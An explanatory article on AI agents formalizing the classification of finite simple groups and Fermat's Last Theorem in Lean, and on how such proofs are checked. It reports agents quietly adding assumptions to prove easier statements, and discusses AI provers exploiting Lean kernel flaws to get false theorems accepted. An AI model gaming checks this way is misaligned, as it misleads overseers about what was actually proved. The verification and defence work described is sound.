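A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row gives a member of the collection, and every transformation has one in the collection that undoes it. The rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group of 24, because any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations.

This group breaks into smaller ones. The identity (rotation by zero degrees) and the half-turns about the three axes through opposite faces form a group of four. These are the same four rotations whichever way up the cube starts, so they form a normal subgroup. Dividing a group by a normal subgroup gives another group, which here has 24/4 = 6 elements.

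A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the identity alone. One example is the group of 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron, a solid with twelve five-sided faces. Apart from the identity, there are 12 rotations by a fifth of a turn, 12 by two fifths, 20 by a third and 15 by a half. A normal subgroup contains either all the rotations of a kind or none of them, so its size must be 1 plus some, all or none of 12, 12, 20 and 15. The size of a subgroup must also divide the size of the group, and the only such sums that divide 60 are 1 and 60.

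Every finite group breaks down into a unique collection of simple groups, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. The classification is the complete list of finite simple groups. It includes the rotation groups of regular polygons with a prime number of sides, and the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps. The rest are sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type and 26 sporadic groups that fit no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

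To prove this, mathematicians had to construct the groups and then show that there are no others. Certificates are well suited to the first task. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), which builds many of the groups explicitly, describes a related project, covering fourteen sporadic groups, in which outside programs generate candidate certificates and Lean checks them. But constructing groups cannot rule out a 27th sporadic group, and much of the difficulty lies in proving that none exists.

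### Why the proof was hard to check

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every non-cyclic finite simple group has an even number of elements. Such a group must contain an involution, a non-identity element that undoes itself, such as a half-turn. Mathematicians could then study an unknown simple group through the centralizer of an involution, the set of elements that commute with it.

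Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step programme in 1972 and announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Synced). However, one case, the quasithin groups, still lacked a full proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied a 1,221-page proof in 2004. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled in another omitted case.

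Very few people could check how all these papers fit together. In a November 2024 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one participant thought the proof was so long that asking people to formalize it was hopeless, but proposed it as a standard challenge for AI because its arguments are far more elementary than those for Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Axiom's plan and the 24 days

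Axiom's staff opened a Slack channel for the project on 1 October 2026 and drew up a blueprint from the literature and existing Lean libraries. It divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. The first agents began claiming tasks on GitHub the next day. Some broke theorems down further, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed statements. An agent that needed an unproved result could hand it to another agent. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles.

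The agents soon started to prove the wrong statements. As 机器之心 describes, they repeatedly added an assumption that made a task easier and then proved the easier version. Here is how that could look with `no_solution`, the lemma from the proof about √2:

```lean
theorem no_solution (m n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Coprime m n)
    (hm : ¬ Even m) : m ^ 2 ≠ 2 * n ^ 2 := ...
```

The extra assumption `hm` makes m odd, so m² is odd and cannot equal 2n². Lean accepts the proof because the statement is true, but the assumption excludes the difficult case, where m is even. Anyone who cites the lemma now has to show that m is odd, or can avoid this by adding the same assumption to their own lemma. An unchanged top-level statement would eventually have blocked such an assumption, but by then a lot of work could depend on it. Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines for this reason.

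On 10 October the agents finished proving that the Monster is simple. They had also shown that it exists, using a 196,884-dimensional algebra that Robert Griess built for the purpose in 1980. Three days later, dozens of agents worked all day and completed only one of the project's intermediate goals. Each remaining task had many unsolved problems hidden in it, and the agents could keep writing valid proofs without getting measurably closer to the goal. Axiom split the tasks into smaller ones and required agents to explain how the small results would combine into the planned result. As in Anthropic's failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents could prove lemmas well before they could tell which ones mattered.

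Lean also had trouble keeping up with the agents' output, so engineers built a shared cache of results that it had already checked.

### How far the result departed from the plan

Published accounts differ on whether the project had 100 or 108 milestones. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, gives both numbers. The initial blueprint that staff gave the agents had 108. The website lists 100 beside the statistics for the finished formalization, so the agents or staff presumably merged or dropped eight.

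The literature behind the proof changed much more. The blueprint took its statements from 139 papers and books, but the finished project lists 715. Though the two totals may have been counted differently, a fivefold difference suggests that the planners could not foresee most of what the proof would require.

The finished code has about 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations (theorems and definitions), or roughly 5,400 declarations for each task in the plan. People therefore chose the main route and its larger stages, and left nearly all the structure below that to the agents. One stage also had to change because the published proof Axiom had chosen for it was wrong.

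### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

For a group G, O(G) is the largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines G as unbalanced if it has an involution with centralizer C such that O(C) is not contained in O(G).

The alternating group on seven cards is an example. Let t swap card 1 with card 2, and card 3 with card 4. Any rearrangement that commutes with t moves cards 5, 6 and 7 only among themselves. The two ways of cycling these three cards, together with the identity, form a normal subgroup of t's centralizer with three elements, an odd number. But the whole group is simple and has an even number of elements, so its own O(G) contains only the identity.

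The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups in which this happens. It lets mathematicians identify an entire group from what they know about one part of it.

Axiom chose to formalize a proof that John Walter published in 1986. Walter's argument starts with a certain family of groups. It relies on the claim that for any group in the family and any involution acting on it, the simple groups that appear inside its centralizer also belong to the family. Without such a guarantee, an argument that keeps moving from a group to a smaller one inside it could reach a group that its assumptions do not cover.

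The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49). PSL₂(q) consists of the 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 and entries from a number system with q elements, where a matrix and its negative count as the same. For q = 49, the entries are numbers a + bi, where a and b are remainders modulo 7 and i² = −1. Replacing i with −i in every entry is an involution, because doing it twice restores the original matrix. It leaves every matrix without an i unchanged, and those matrices form PSL₂(7). But Walter's family excludes PSL₂(7), because 7 is a Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of 2), as 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) explains.

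This did not make the Unbalanced Group Theorem false, but Axiom could no longer follow Walter's proof. Mathematicians have spent decades rewriting the classification in a more orderly "second-generation" form. Axiom could have borrowed the later argument, but that would have added a huge number of dependencies. The company instead consulted Solomon and Richard Lyons, who had both worked on the original classification. A theory Solomon had published in 1976 suggested a way around the problem.

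The agents then proved a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which gives conditions under which a simple group found in one subgroup survives when mathematicians compare it with another. Together with known results, it yields the version of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs. Axiom published the argument in a 35-page paper. According to 虎嗅网, human mathematicians devised the new approach and the AI system supplied the proof.

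After the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter way to close the gap, which uses only first-generation methods and doesn't need the new theorem. The gap was easier to close than it had first appeared, but nobody had done so in the 40 years since Walter's paper, probably because nobody had noticed it.

### Hundreds of errors, or 34

Reported counts of the errors the agents found range from 34 to several hundred because they measure different things. The agents logged hundreds of anomalies, most of them misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions. Axiom singles out 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that the team had to resolve.

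机器之心 reports that even the 34 noteworthy problems include slips and omitted conditions, alongside steps that the team had to derive again, so it would be wrong to count them as 34 broken proofs. They average about one every 440 pages over the 15,000 pages of the proof. Some journalists made them sound worse. 虎嗅网 calls them major logical deviations, and Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, calls them substantial discrepancies.

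The least serious errors are ones a reader can correct on the spot, such as a misprint or a missing condition that holds wherever the author uses the lemma. A false lemma takes more work to fix. In Aschbacher and Smith's book on quasithin groups, which closed the famous gap, a lemma asserts that two quantities are equal. The agents found that for a group called SL₂(5), one of them is 1 when the equation requires 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true, but later reasoning relied on the equality, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

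Walter's closure claim was the most serious error because correcting the statement was not enough, and the proof needed a different argument. None of the errors made the classification false.

### FormaTheoria, a project without a blueprint

A team led from Tsinghua University had already formalized the early part of the classification when Axiom began. The team's system, FormaTheoria, has no blueprint. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system takes a theorem from a book, translates it into Lean and tries to prove it. If the proof needs a result that isn't in Lean yet, the system pauses, finds the source of that result, formalizes it in the same way and then resumes. That result may require others, so the system discovers the dependency graph as it works.

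The team supplied three books, and FormaTheoria followed their references to twelve more books and papers, which account for 680 of the 1,037 pages it consulted. The number of sources grew fivefold, as it did in Axiom's project.

Between 22 January and 2 August 2026, the system proved four major theorems, beginning with Feit and Thompson's and ending with the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which classifies the simple groups that contain a special kind of subgroup called strongly embedded. The code has more than 994,000 lines. The proof of the Bender–Suzuki theorem uses 30,298 of the project's declarations, with 186,187 dependencies between them. Half of these declarations have at most two layers of project results beneath them, but the longest chain of dependencies has 458 steps. Most of the work could therefore proceed in parallel, but a small part had to be done almost one step at a time.

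Page count was a poor guide to how much work a text would take to formalize. One eight-page section needed about 4,000 lines of Lean, and another of the same length needed 73,000. A planner who divides a book evenly by pages could therefore give one contributor eighteen times as much work as another.

*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reported on 3 September that Yuan Zhou, one of the team's leaders, said a formalization of the full classification was still a huge distance away. Axiom announced such a formalization less than eight weeks later. About 1.2 million lines of its code came from the Tsinghua team's repository, which had kept growing. Those lines make up under 3% of the total, but they include theorems on which the rest of the classification depends.

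### Errors in the books, and errors in the translation

FormaTheoria found errors similar to those Axiom's agents found. Most needed only a small correction. An index in a proof by Graham Higman ran one step too far, and the system fixed it without help. A lemma in a book by Thomas Peterfalvi omitted the condition that a certain number is odd. The lemma as printed was false, but Peterfalvi's argument was sound because he had shown that the number was odd before using the lemma.

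Another misprint stopped the system until a person intervened. A definition used in the proof of Feit and Thompson's theorem named the wrong group, M instead of H. Two books contain the same mistake, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

The system also found counterexamples to the version of Dickson's theorem in a textbook by Bertram Huppert. The theorem lists the subgroups of PSL₂(pᶠ), where p is a prime. Some of these subgroups have pᵐ · t elements, where t must satisfy two divisibility conditions. For odd p, Huppert's text requires t to divide (pᵐ − 1)/2 and pᶠ − 1. The factor ½ belongs in the second condition, so t should divide pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/2. For PSL₂(49) and m = 1, the printed version allows only t = 1 and 3, since t must divide 3 and 48. The corrected version requires t to divide 6 and 24, so it also allows 2 and 6. Someone relying on the textbook would miss a subgroup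 with 7 × 6 = 42 elements.

It is often hard to tell an error in a book from a mistake in translating it into Lean, because both can make a lemma impossible to prove. In one case, Peterfalvi defined two symbols nine pages before he used them. The translation left out the definitions, and the prover got stuck on a statement that was correct in the book.

A mistranslation can also make a lemma too easy. The first Lean version of Peterfalvi's theorem 12.6 included the theorem's conclusions among its assumptions. FormaTheoria proved it immediately, and the mistake came to light only during the later proof of 12.16, where using the theorem required already having proved its conclusions. Axiom had the same problem with added assumptions, and Lean accepted the useless proofs in both projects. Nie and colleagues used a separate AI reviewer to compare translations with the books. In one part of Peterfalvi's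 book, it sent back eleven of the fourteen sections at least once.

In that part of the book, the sections that relied most on results from other sections tended to need the largest share of repairs to their declarations. The share of repairs was more closely linked to this reliance than to a section's size. Someone dividing a proof among many contributors should therefore expect more trouble at the boundaries between pieces than inside them.

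### Why referees had missed them

Many of these errors are hard to see when reading a single paper, as referees usually do. Experts correct misprints in their heads without noticing. A missing condition does no harm in a paper where it holds anyway, but it can mislead someone who cites the lemma elsewhere. Walter's claim and the quasithin lemma both fail for particular groups that a general argument can easily overlook.

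Readers did find some errors without Lean. In the errata list for the second-generation proof, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 people by name, including Thompson. Such public records are unusual. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that corrections mostly remain in the folklore of a field while the published paper stays uncorrected. He asked AI systems to check a few dozen papers in his own areas, without formalizing them. They flagged mistakes in five papers, including one of his own, and the mistakes in all five were real. This takes much less work than formalization, but the systems may miss errors.

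The classification survived, which suggests that group theorists were better at judging which theorems are true than at writing flawless proofs. The Imperial College team had reached a similar conclusion after the faulty lemma in Roby's paper. But hundreds of mathematicians have used the classification for decades and would probably have noticed if it were badly wrong, so it would be risky to assume that less important results with flawed proofs are also true.

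The agents found the flaw in Walter's argument only because they had to prove the Unbalanced Group Theorem. If Axiom had assumed the theorem as a known result, as Buzzard's team plans to do with theorems from the 1980s, the agents would have missed the mistake in the published proof.

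## How the parts are assembled and what the check trusts

A theorem may remain unproved even when Lean has accepted a proof for every lemma in its plan. Each proof can rely on other lemmas, so the lemmas must also fit together without circular dependencies. In an ordinary Lean project, the kernel ensures this by checking the results in order. Teams of agents often check lemmas separately to save time, so they must also check the assembly.

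### When separate proofs add up

Suppose a node has the statement S, and its proof cites two other nodes, its children, with statements S₁ and S₂. Checking the proof gives a function that turns proofs of S₁ and S₂ into a proof of S. This check is local because it doesn't depend on how, or whether, anyone has proved S₁ and S₂.

Local checks of all the nodes establish the top-level statement under three conditions:

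- Each proof cites its children's statements exactly as they appear in the children's own nodes.
- All nodes share the same definitions and axioms.
- The graph is finite and has no cycles, and every path down from the theorem ends in an axiom or in a node whose proof needs no other node.

The argument is by induction on height. Each axiom and each node without children has height 0, and every other node is one higher than its highest child. Everything at height 0 is either an axiom or has a complete proof. If the same is true of everything up to some height, then a node one level up relies only on axioms and nodes with complete proofs, and inserting those proofs into its own makes its proof complete too. Repeating this step eventually reaches the theorem. In the blueprint for √2, `even_of_even_sq` and `lowest_terms` have height 0, `no_solution` has height 1, and the theorem has height 2.

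The argument fails if any condition is not met. If someone proves `no_solution` only for odd m but the theorem uses it for every m, the even cases remain unproved. If one file defines a number as small when it is below 10 and another when it is below 100, the second file can prove that 50 is small, but that statement is false under the first file's definition.

Axioms can clash in the same way. The usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. One contributor could assume it and another could assume its negation without either reaching a contradiction alone. A theorem that combined their work would rest on contradictory assumptions, from which any statement follows.

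A cycle does the most damage. Let lemma A be 0 = 1 and lemma B be 1 = 2. Adding 1 to both sides of A gives B, and subtracting 1 from both sides of B gives A. Lean accepts both arguments:

```lean
theorem B_from_A (h : 0 = 1) : 1 = 2 := by omega
theorem A_from_B (h : 1 = 2) : 0 = 1 := by omega
```

(`omega` is a tactic for simple arithmetic.) Both lemmas are false, but each passes its local check when the exact statement of the other is assumed. Because the lemmas depend on each other, neither has a height, so the induction can't start.

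Such a circle is impossible inside one Lean project, where a proof can cite only earlier results. On Prove2Me, the platform that Anthropic's agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem, proofs import statements whose proofs are stored elsewhere, so the files for A and B would both compile. The platform would still not mark either as proved, because each depends on the other being proved first. To prevent other mismatches, Chen and colleagues keep projects with different Mathlib versions apart and reject proofs that add axioms.

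Prove2Me lets a theorem have several proofs. Suppose one agent proves C directly, a second proves D from C, and a third proves C again, from D. Both lemmas are true, and the platform marks them correctly. But someone who exports one proof of each could pick the proof of C from D and the proof of D from C, which together are circular. The team therefore has to check the particular set of proofs it releases.

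### From "proved" to checked

When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August 2026, every node had passed only a local check. A Claude agent told the team that somebody still had to fetch all the files again, recompile them elsewhere, match each proof to its statement, and confirm that the graph was complete and had no cycles. Each proof also had to depend only on the three standard axioms and the children it declared. An undeclared child would be missing from the graph, so a check for cycles could miss one that ran through it.

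The team recompiled all 29,511 items outside the platform the next morning. The agent had estimated that combining them into a single Lean project would take about a week, mostly to remove duplicates, but the team built the project a day later. Anthropic then ran two outside tools on the released files, comparator and nanoda.

| Step | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|
| Recompile every item outside the platform | The platform marked a node as proved by mistake |
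| Check the dependency graph | Lemmas rely on one another in a circle, or a branch ends in an unproved lemma |
| Build everything as one project | Separately checked files use conflicting definitions |
| List the theorem's axioms | The proof relies on a `sorry`, an extra assumption or the compiler |
| Compare the statement with a reference file | The agents proved a different theorem |
| Replay the whole proof through the kernel | A result entered the project without passing the kernel |
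| Run nanoda, an independent kernel | The official kernel has an error that nanoda doesn't share |

The single build covers several of the earlier steps again, since Lean would reject a project with circular dependencies. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. It also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.

A clean list of axioms does not guarantee that a theorem is true. In 2023, members of the Lean community discussed a trick that made Lean accept a false theorem and report that it used no axioms. Buzzard asked what would happen if he finished his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and someone accused him of using this trick. Another participant, Oliver Nash, replied that there has to be trust somewhere.

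Comparator greatly reduces how much people have to take on trust. Someone the user trusts writes a short file, called the challenge, that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. For the square root of 2, the challenge would need only `import Mathlib` and the statement of `sqrt_two_irrational`, without the three lemmas.

The prover submits a second file with the same theorem and a proof, which may rely on thousands of lemmas. Comparator builds this file in a sandbox so that it can't tamper with the rest of the computer, then exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox. If the proof passes, the theorem statements in the two files match, including every definition they use; the kernel accepts the proof; and the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list. The user sets that list in advance, according to comparator's documentation on Reservoir.

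In the Fermat project, the challenge imported only Mathlib, so none of the agents' thousands of definitions could change what the theorem meant. People had to read the challenge and the Mathlib definitions behind it, but not the 13 million lines of proof.

### What checking costs

A clean build of the Fermat proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. The agents took 11 days to find the proof, about 45 times as long. If such a machine rents for $5 an hour, a build costs about $30, a ten-thousandth of the $300,000 that The Next Web estimated for the agents' output.

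Most people can't run this check on a home computer. On his Xena blog, Buzzard reports that the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Lean was sluggish even on the machine Anthropic let him use, which had about 500 GB of memory. A sceptic who didn't want to depend on Anthropic's hardware could rent a similar machine.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a successful check to mean what it appears to mean. The kernel is the most obvious part. The official kernel also relies on other software, including Lean's memory manager and a library for arithmetic on very large numbers.

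The axioms and rules of Lean's logic must also be consistent. Logicians have proved that they are, assuming ordinary set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added. Broekhoff (2025) covers this result in a talk on Lean's foundations. Most mathematicians are comfortable with the assumption, but no check in Lean can remove it.

The compiler belongs to the trusted base only when a proof uses it. The kernel normally does calculations itself, step by step. To save time, a proof can instead have Lean run compiled code and accept the answer. According to the Lean manual, each such calculation has added its own axiom to the axiom list since version 4.29. Other kernels can't check these proofs because they have no access to the compiler. The Fermat proof uses only the standard axioms, so it doesn't depend on such calculations.

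The trusted base also includes hardware. A fault in a processor or memory chip could in principle make a checker accept an invalid proof, though the same fault is very unlikely to recur with a different checker on another machine.

Finally, people have to trust the tool that displays the statement. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a familiar symbol might not have its usual meaning. In a Lean community discussion in September 2025, Jason Rute listed this among the questions to ask about a large AI-written project. Comparator helps because a trusted person writes the challenge without importing the prover's notation. Some independent checkers can also print a statement in a raw form that custom notation doesn't affect.

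Comparator adds a little to the trusted base itself, since its own code and its sandbox have to work.

### The flaws of summer 2026

A kernel has a soundness flaw if it can accept a proof of a false statement. One flaw is enough to "prove" any theorem. In July and August 2026, people found several such flaws in Lean's official kernel, mostly with the help of AI.

Patrick Hulin found one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it, and that it didn't affect comparator.

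The next flaw was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that both Lean and nanoda accepted the disproof, although it was wrong. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July. The developers say they pushed a fix an hour later, in an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

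This flaw could get a false theorem past comparator. Nanoda had a different flaw, which its developers had only just fixed, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that a single proof could exploit both. Two kernels with unrelated flaws can therefore both accept a false theorem if whoever wrote the proof knows about both flaws.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes further repairs on 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported another kernel flaw, which he found with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two false proofs from it. Nanoda rejected both, but it shared a separate flaw with the official kernel and accepted a false proof based on that one. The developers believe that lean4lean, a third kernel, doesn't have this shared flaw. The release also fixed a memory fault that could have led the official kernel to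 accept a false proof, and replaced an arithmetic library whose older versions gave wrong answers in rare cases.

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of problem, again with GPT-5.6. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a tiny "proof" of the theorem with the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays beside accepted theorems. The kernel was working correctly, but for one text-handling function, the compiled code gave a different answer from the function's definition in Lean. The proof relied on the compiled code, so its axiom list showed a fourth axiom beside the standard three. Anyone who checked the list would have noticed, and comparator would have rejected the proof unless the user had permitted that axiom. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

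A kernel flaw is harder to catch because a false proof can have an ordinary axiom list. The main defence is to recheck the proof with other kernels.

### More kernels

Lean now has several kernels. Besides the official one, written in C++, the Lean manual lists nanoda, lean4lean and two formally verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains why someone would write a kernel in Lean itself. Such a kernel is less independent than one written in another language, but Lean is also a proof assistant, so people can use it to prove the kernel correct. The manual still describes lean4lean as only partly verified.

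Verifying a kernel does not remove the need for trust, since some kernel has to check the proof that it is correct. The public arena for Lean kernels uses con-leche's Lean code as one of its tests, and nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel all accept it.

In Lean Kernel Arena's largest group of tests, the official kernel passes all 150. *Checker "nanoda"* lists 148 passes, and *Checker "lean4lean"* lists 143. These scores probably make the official kernel look more reliable than it is, because the developers add tests for its flaws as they fix them, and a test can't cover a flaw that nobody has found.

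An extra kernel helps more when its mistakes differ from those of the other kernels. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel that an AI agent wrote entirely with Claude Code, in a new programming language. If Claude writes both a proof and the program that checks it, both may contain the same mistakes, even though they share no code. The kernel neither accepts nor rejects proofs that use parts of Lean it doesn't support yet.

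### Why AI provers need stricter checks

According to the Lean manual, the blue check marks and the axiom list are enough for everyday work by honest authors. For unreviewed AI-written proofs, which it classifies as possibly malicious, it recommends comparator with several kernels.

An AI prover could exploit a flaw in Lean's kernel without intending to cheat. A person writing an ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger such a flaw by accident, because doing so usually takes a strange construction that serves no mathematical purpose. But an AI prover makes a huge number of attempts, and developers often train such systems by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. If exploiting a flaw is easier than doing the mathematics, training can reward the exploit. More capable provers are more likely to find flaws, and in the summer of 2026 AI systems were already good at finding them.

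The same ability helps Lean's maintainers, who can use AI to look for flaws and fix them before anyone relies on them. This works only if the maintainers search at least as hard as the provers do.

Anthropic's agents finished the Fermat proof on 17 August, four days before the release that fixed the flaw shared by the official kernel and nanoda. Agreement between those two kernels was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared at the time.

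Buzzard himself looked for signs of cheating. He compiled the code, ran comparator, and wrote that "it checks out". According to The Next Web, he then asked an AI agent to flag every line in the repository that was neither a definition nor a proof, since many ways of interfering with Lean need some other kind of code. He read the roughly 100 lines it found and saw that they only defined a tactic that the proofs used for convenience. He also reported that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness flaws in the version that the project used.

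He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely to have completed the proof, and that the code was plainly developing the mathematics the proof needs. His search was limited because he relied on an agent to find the suspicious lines, and it would not have flagged a kernel flaw used inside something that looked like a normal definition. But the agents' behavior supports his conclusion. They kept running into false lemmas and correcting them up to the last evening, which they would not have needed to do if they had found a way to prove any statement.

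Anyone still in doubt can check the published files. If someone finds another kernel flaw, people can run the same proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through the repaired kernel, without having to reread it or find a new one.

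## What a fully formal top-level statement buys

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems, but a reader who wants to know whether it proves Fermat's Last Theorem has to check only the top-level statement and every definition it uses, including the definitions inside those definitions. Lean has checked that the other theorems lead to that statement. The reader also has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the rest of the trusted base. Everything else in the proof can be oddly named or differ from the published proof without affecting the result.

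*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reading a fully formal top-level statement saves. Carleson's theorem is about rebuilding a periodic function from simple waves. The formalization, which also covers a far more general version, has about 35,600 lines. The main statements, and all the definitions that Mathlib lacks, are in one file of 170 lines, less than 0.5% of the project. About a quarter of those lines are basic definitions on their way into Mathlib, where other people will review them too.

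*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) suggests spending the time saved on judging whether the result is significant and its proof insightful.

### Misstated lemmas and misstated theorems

The blueprint for √2 shows why a mistake in a lemma does much less damage than a mistake in the theorem. If a lemma is too strong, it is false, so nobody can prove it. For example, `no_solution` would be false without its condition on common factors.

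A lemma that is too weak may be easy to prove. `lowest_terms` is supposed to produce two numbers m and n with no common factor. Suppose its author forgets that requirement:

```lean
theorem lowest_terms (h : ¬ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2)) :
    ∃ m n : ℕ, m ^ 2 = 2 * n ^ 2 :=
  ⟨0, 0, by norm_num⟩
```

The proof just sets both numbers to 0. But the main proof has to give `no_solution` a proof that m and n have no common factor, and the weaker lemma no longer provides one, so Lean rejects the main proof. If the weaker lemma had still been enough to prove the main theorem, the mistake would have done no harm.

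Now suppose the mistake is in the top-level statement:

```lean
theorem sqrt_two_irrational (m n : ℕ) : (m / n) ^ 2 ≠ 2
```

In this statement, m and n are natural numbers, so Lean rounds m/n down to a whole number, and 3/2 becomes 1. The theorem shows only that 2 is not the square of a whole number, although it appears to say that no fraction squared equals 2. The weaker claim is true and needs none of the lemmas. No other proof relies on the theorem, so none can fail because it is too weak. The kernel and every independent checker accept it, and its list of axioms shows no problem. Comparator would also miss the error if the trusted person who wrote the reference statement had made the same mistake.

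The main clue that a formal statement is wrong is that its proof is too easy, which is how Tao caught the wrong version of an Erdős problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses this clue deliberately. It translates the main theorems of papers from a leading journal into Lean, without proofs. AI systems were asked to look for subtle errors in the translations and invited to try for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, since either would suggest that the Lean statement was wrong.

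### Reading four top-level statements

The amount of reading depends on the objects in the statement, and has little to do with the length of the proof.

| Theorem | What a reader has to check | What a reader can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Natural numbers, addition, powers | Elliptic curves, modular forms |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | Finite sets, sums, subgroups, cosets | Entropy |
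| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Several layers of recent, abstract definitions | The estimates in the proof |
| Classification of finite simple groups | All the families of Lie type and 26 sporadic groups | The argument that there are no others |

Fermat's Last Theorem is close to ideal. Apart from names and layout, this is the whole statement:

```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : n ≥ 3)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) :
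    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Imperial College London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* says that Diophantus, who lived about 1,800 years ago, could have understood the theorem. A modern reader has to know that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the statement requires a, b and c to be positive. Otherwise, 0³ + 5³ = 5³ would be a counterexample.

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem takes a little more reading, because readers have to check how Lean counts the members of a set and what it means for cosets to cover a set. But the top-level statement doesn't mention entropy, so they can skip the work on entropy that took up so much of the project.

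The Liquid Tensor Experiment was much harder to audit. Its main theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, a recent framework for combining algebra with topology, and few mathematicians can read the definitions and see at once whether they are right. Becker and colleagues describe a strategy, used at least as early as this project, of proving basic facts about each definition. For example, someone who had defined a square root function could prove that it gives 3 for 9 and 0 for 0, but a wrong definition might pass both tests. A better test is to prove that, for every x ≥ 0, the function returns a non-negative number whose square is x. Only one number fits that description, so no wrong definition could pass.

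In a related test of their own work, Becker and colleagues derived the classical version of Carleson's theorem from their general one. The classical statement needs only one definition that is not in Mathlib, while the general statement needs many new ones. They count the derivation as some evidence that they stated the general theorem correctly. It shows that the general theorem is strong enough to cover the classical case. But the derivation would still have worked if they had accidentally added a condition that holds for ordinary periodic functions and fails in most other settings.

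Two people can also define the same thing separately and prove that their definitions agree. When an AI system formalized a result related to the abc conjecture in 2025, Bhavik Mehta told the Lean community that one of the first things he did was compare the AI's definitions with ones he and a colleague had written before any AI was involved.

For some theorems, an expert still has to check every definition behind the top-level statement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) formalizes part of a famous result about quantum computing, with all the code written by AI agents. The team and one of the original paper's authors then audited the top-level theorem, following each definition down to Lean's most basic notions to look for weakened conclusions and unintended assumptions.

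### The short statement of the classification

The classification of finite simple groups has a short top-level statement with a huge amount beneath it. Van Doorn (2019), in *A Formal Abstract of the Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, stated the theorem in Lean seven years before anyone formalized its proof. In outline, it looks like this:

```lean
theorem classification (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G]
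    [IsSimpleGroup G] :
    CyclicOfPrimeOrder G ∨ Alternating G ∨ LieType G ∨ Sporadic G
```

The symbol ∨ means "or". Nearly all the reading is in the definitions behind the last two names. To define the groups of Lie type, van Doorn's team needed a good deal of algebraic geometry, and they specified each group with 14 pieces of data. They defined five of the sporadic groups as symmetries of special combinatorial designs, seven through the Leech lattice, a regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, and eight through the Monster. The remaining six needed separate definitions.

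An auditor has to look mainly for places where these definitions are too broad. If a definition is too narrow, some simple group is missing from the list, so the theorem is false and nobody can prove it. But a definition that is too broad makes the theorem easier to prove. In the extreme case, `Sporadic` might accidentally apply to every group, and the proof would take one line.

Proving the converse, that every group on the list is finite and simple, would help but would not be enough. Someone could define `LieType` to mean "finite and simple", and both directions would then be trivially true. The classification is valuable because it describes the groups explicitly, and a person has to read the definitions to check that the formal version does too.

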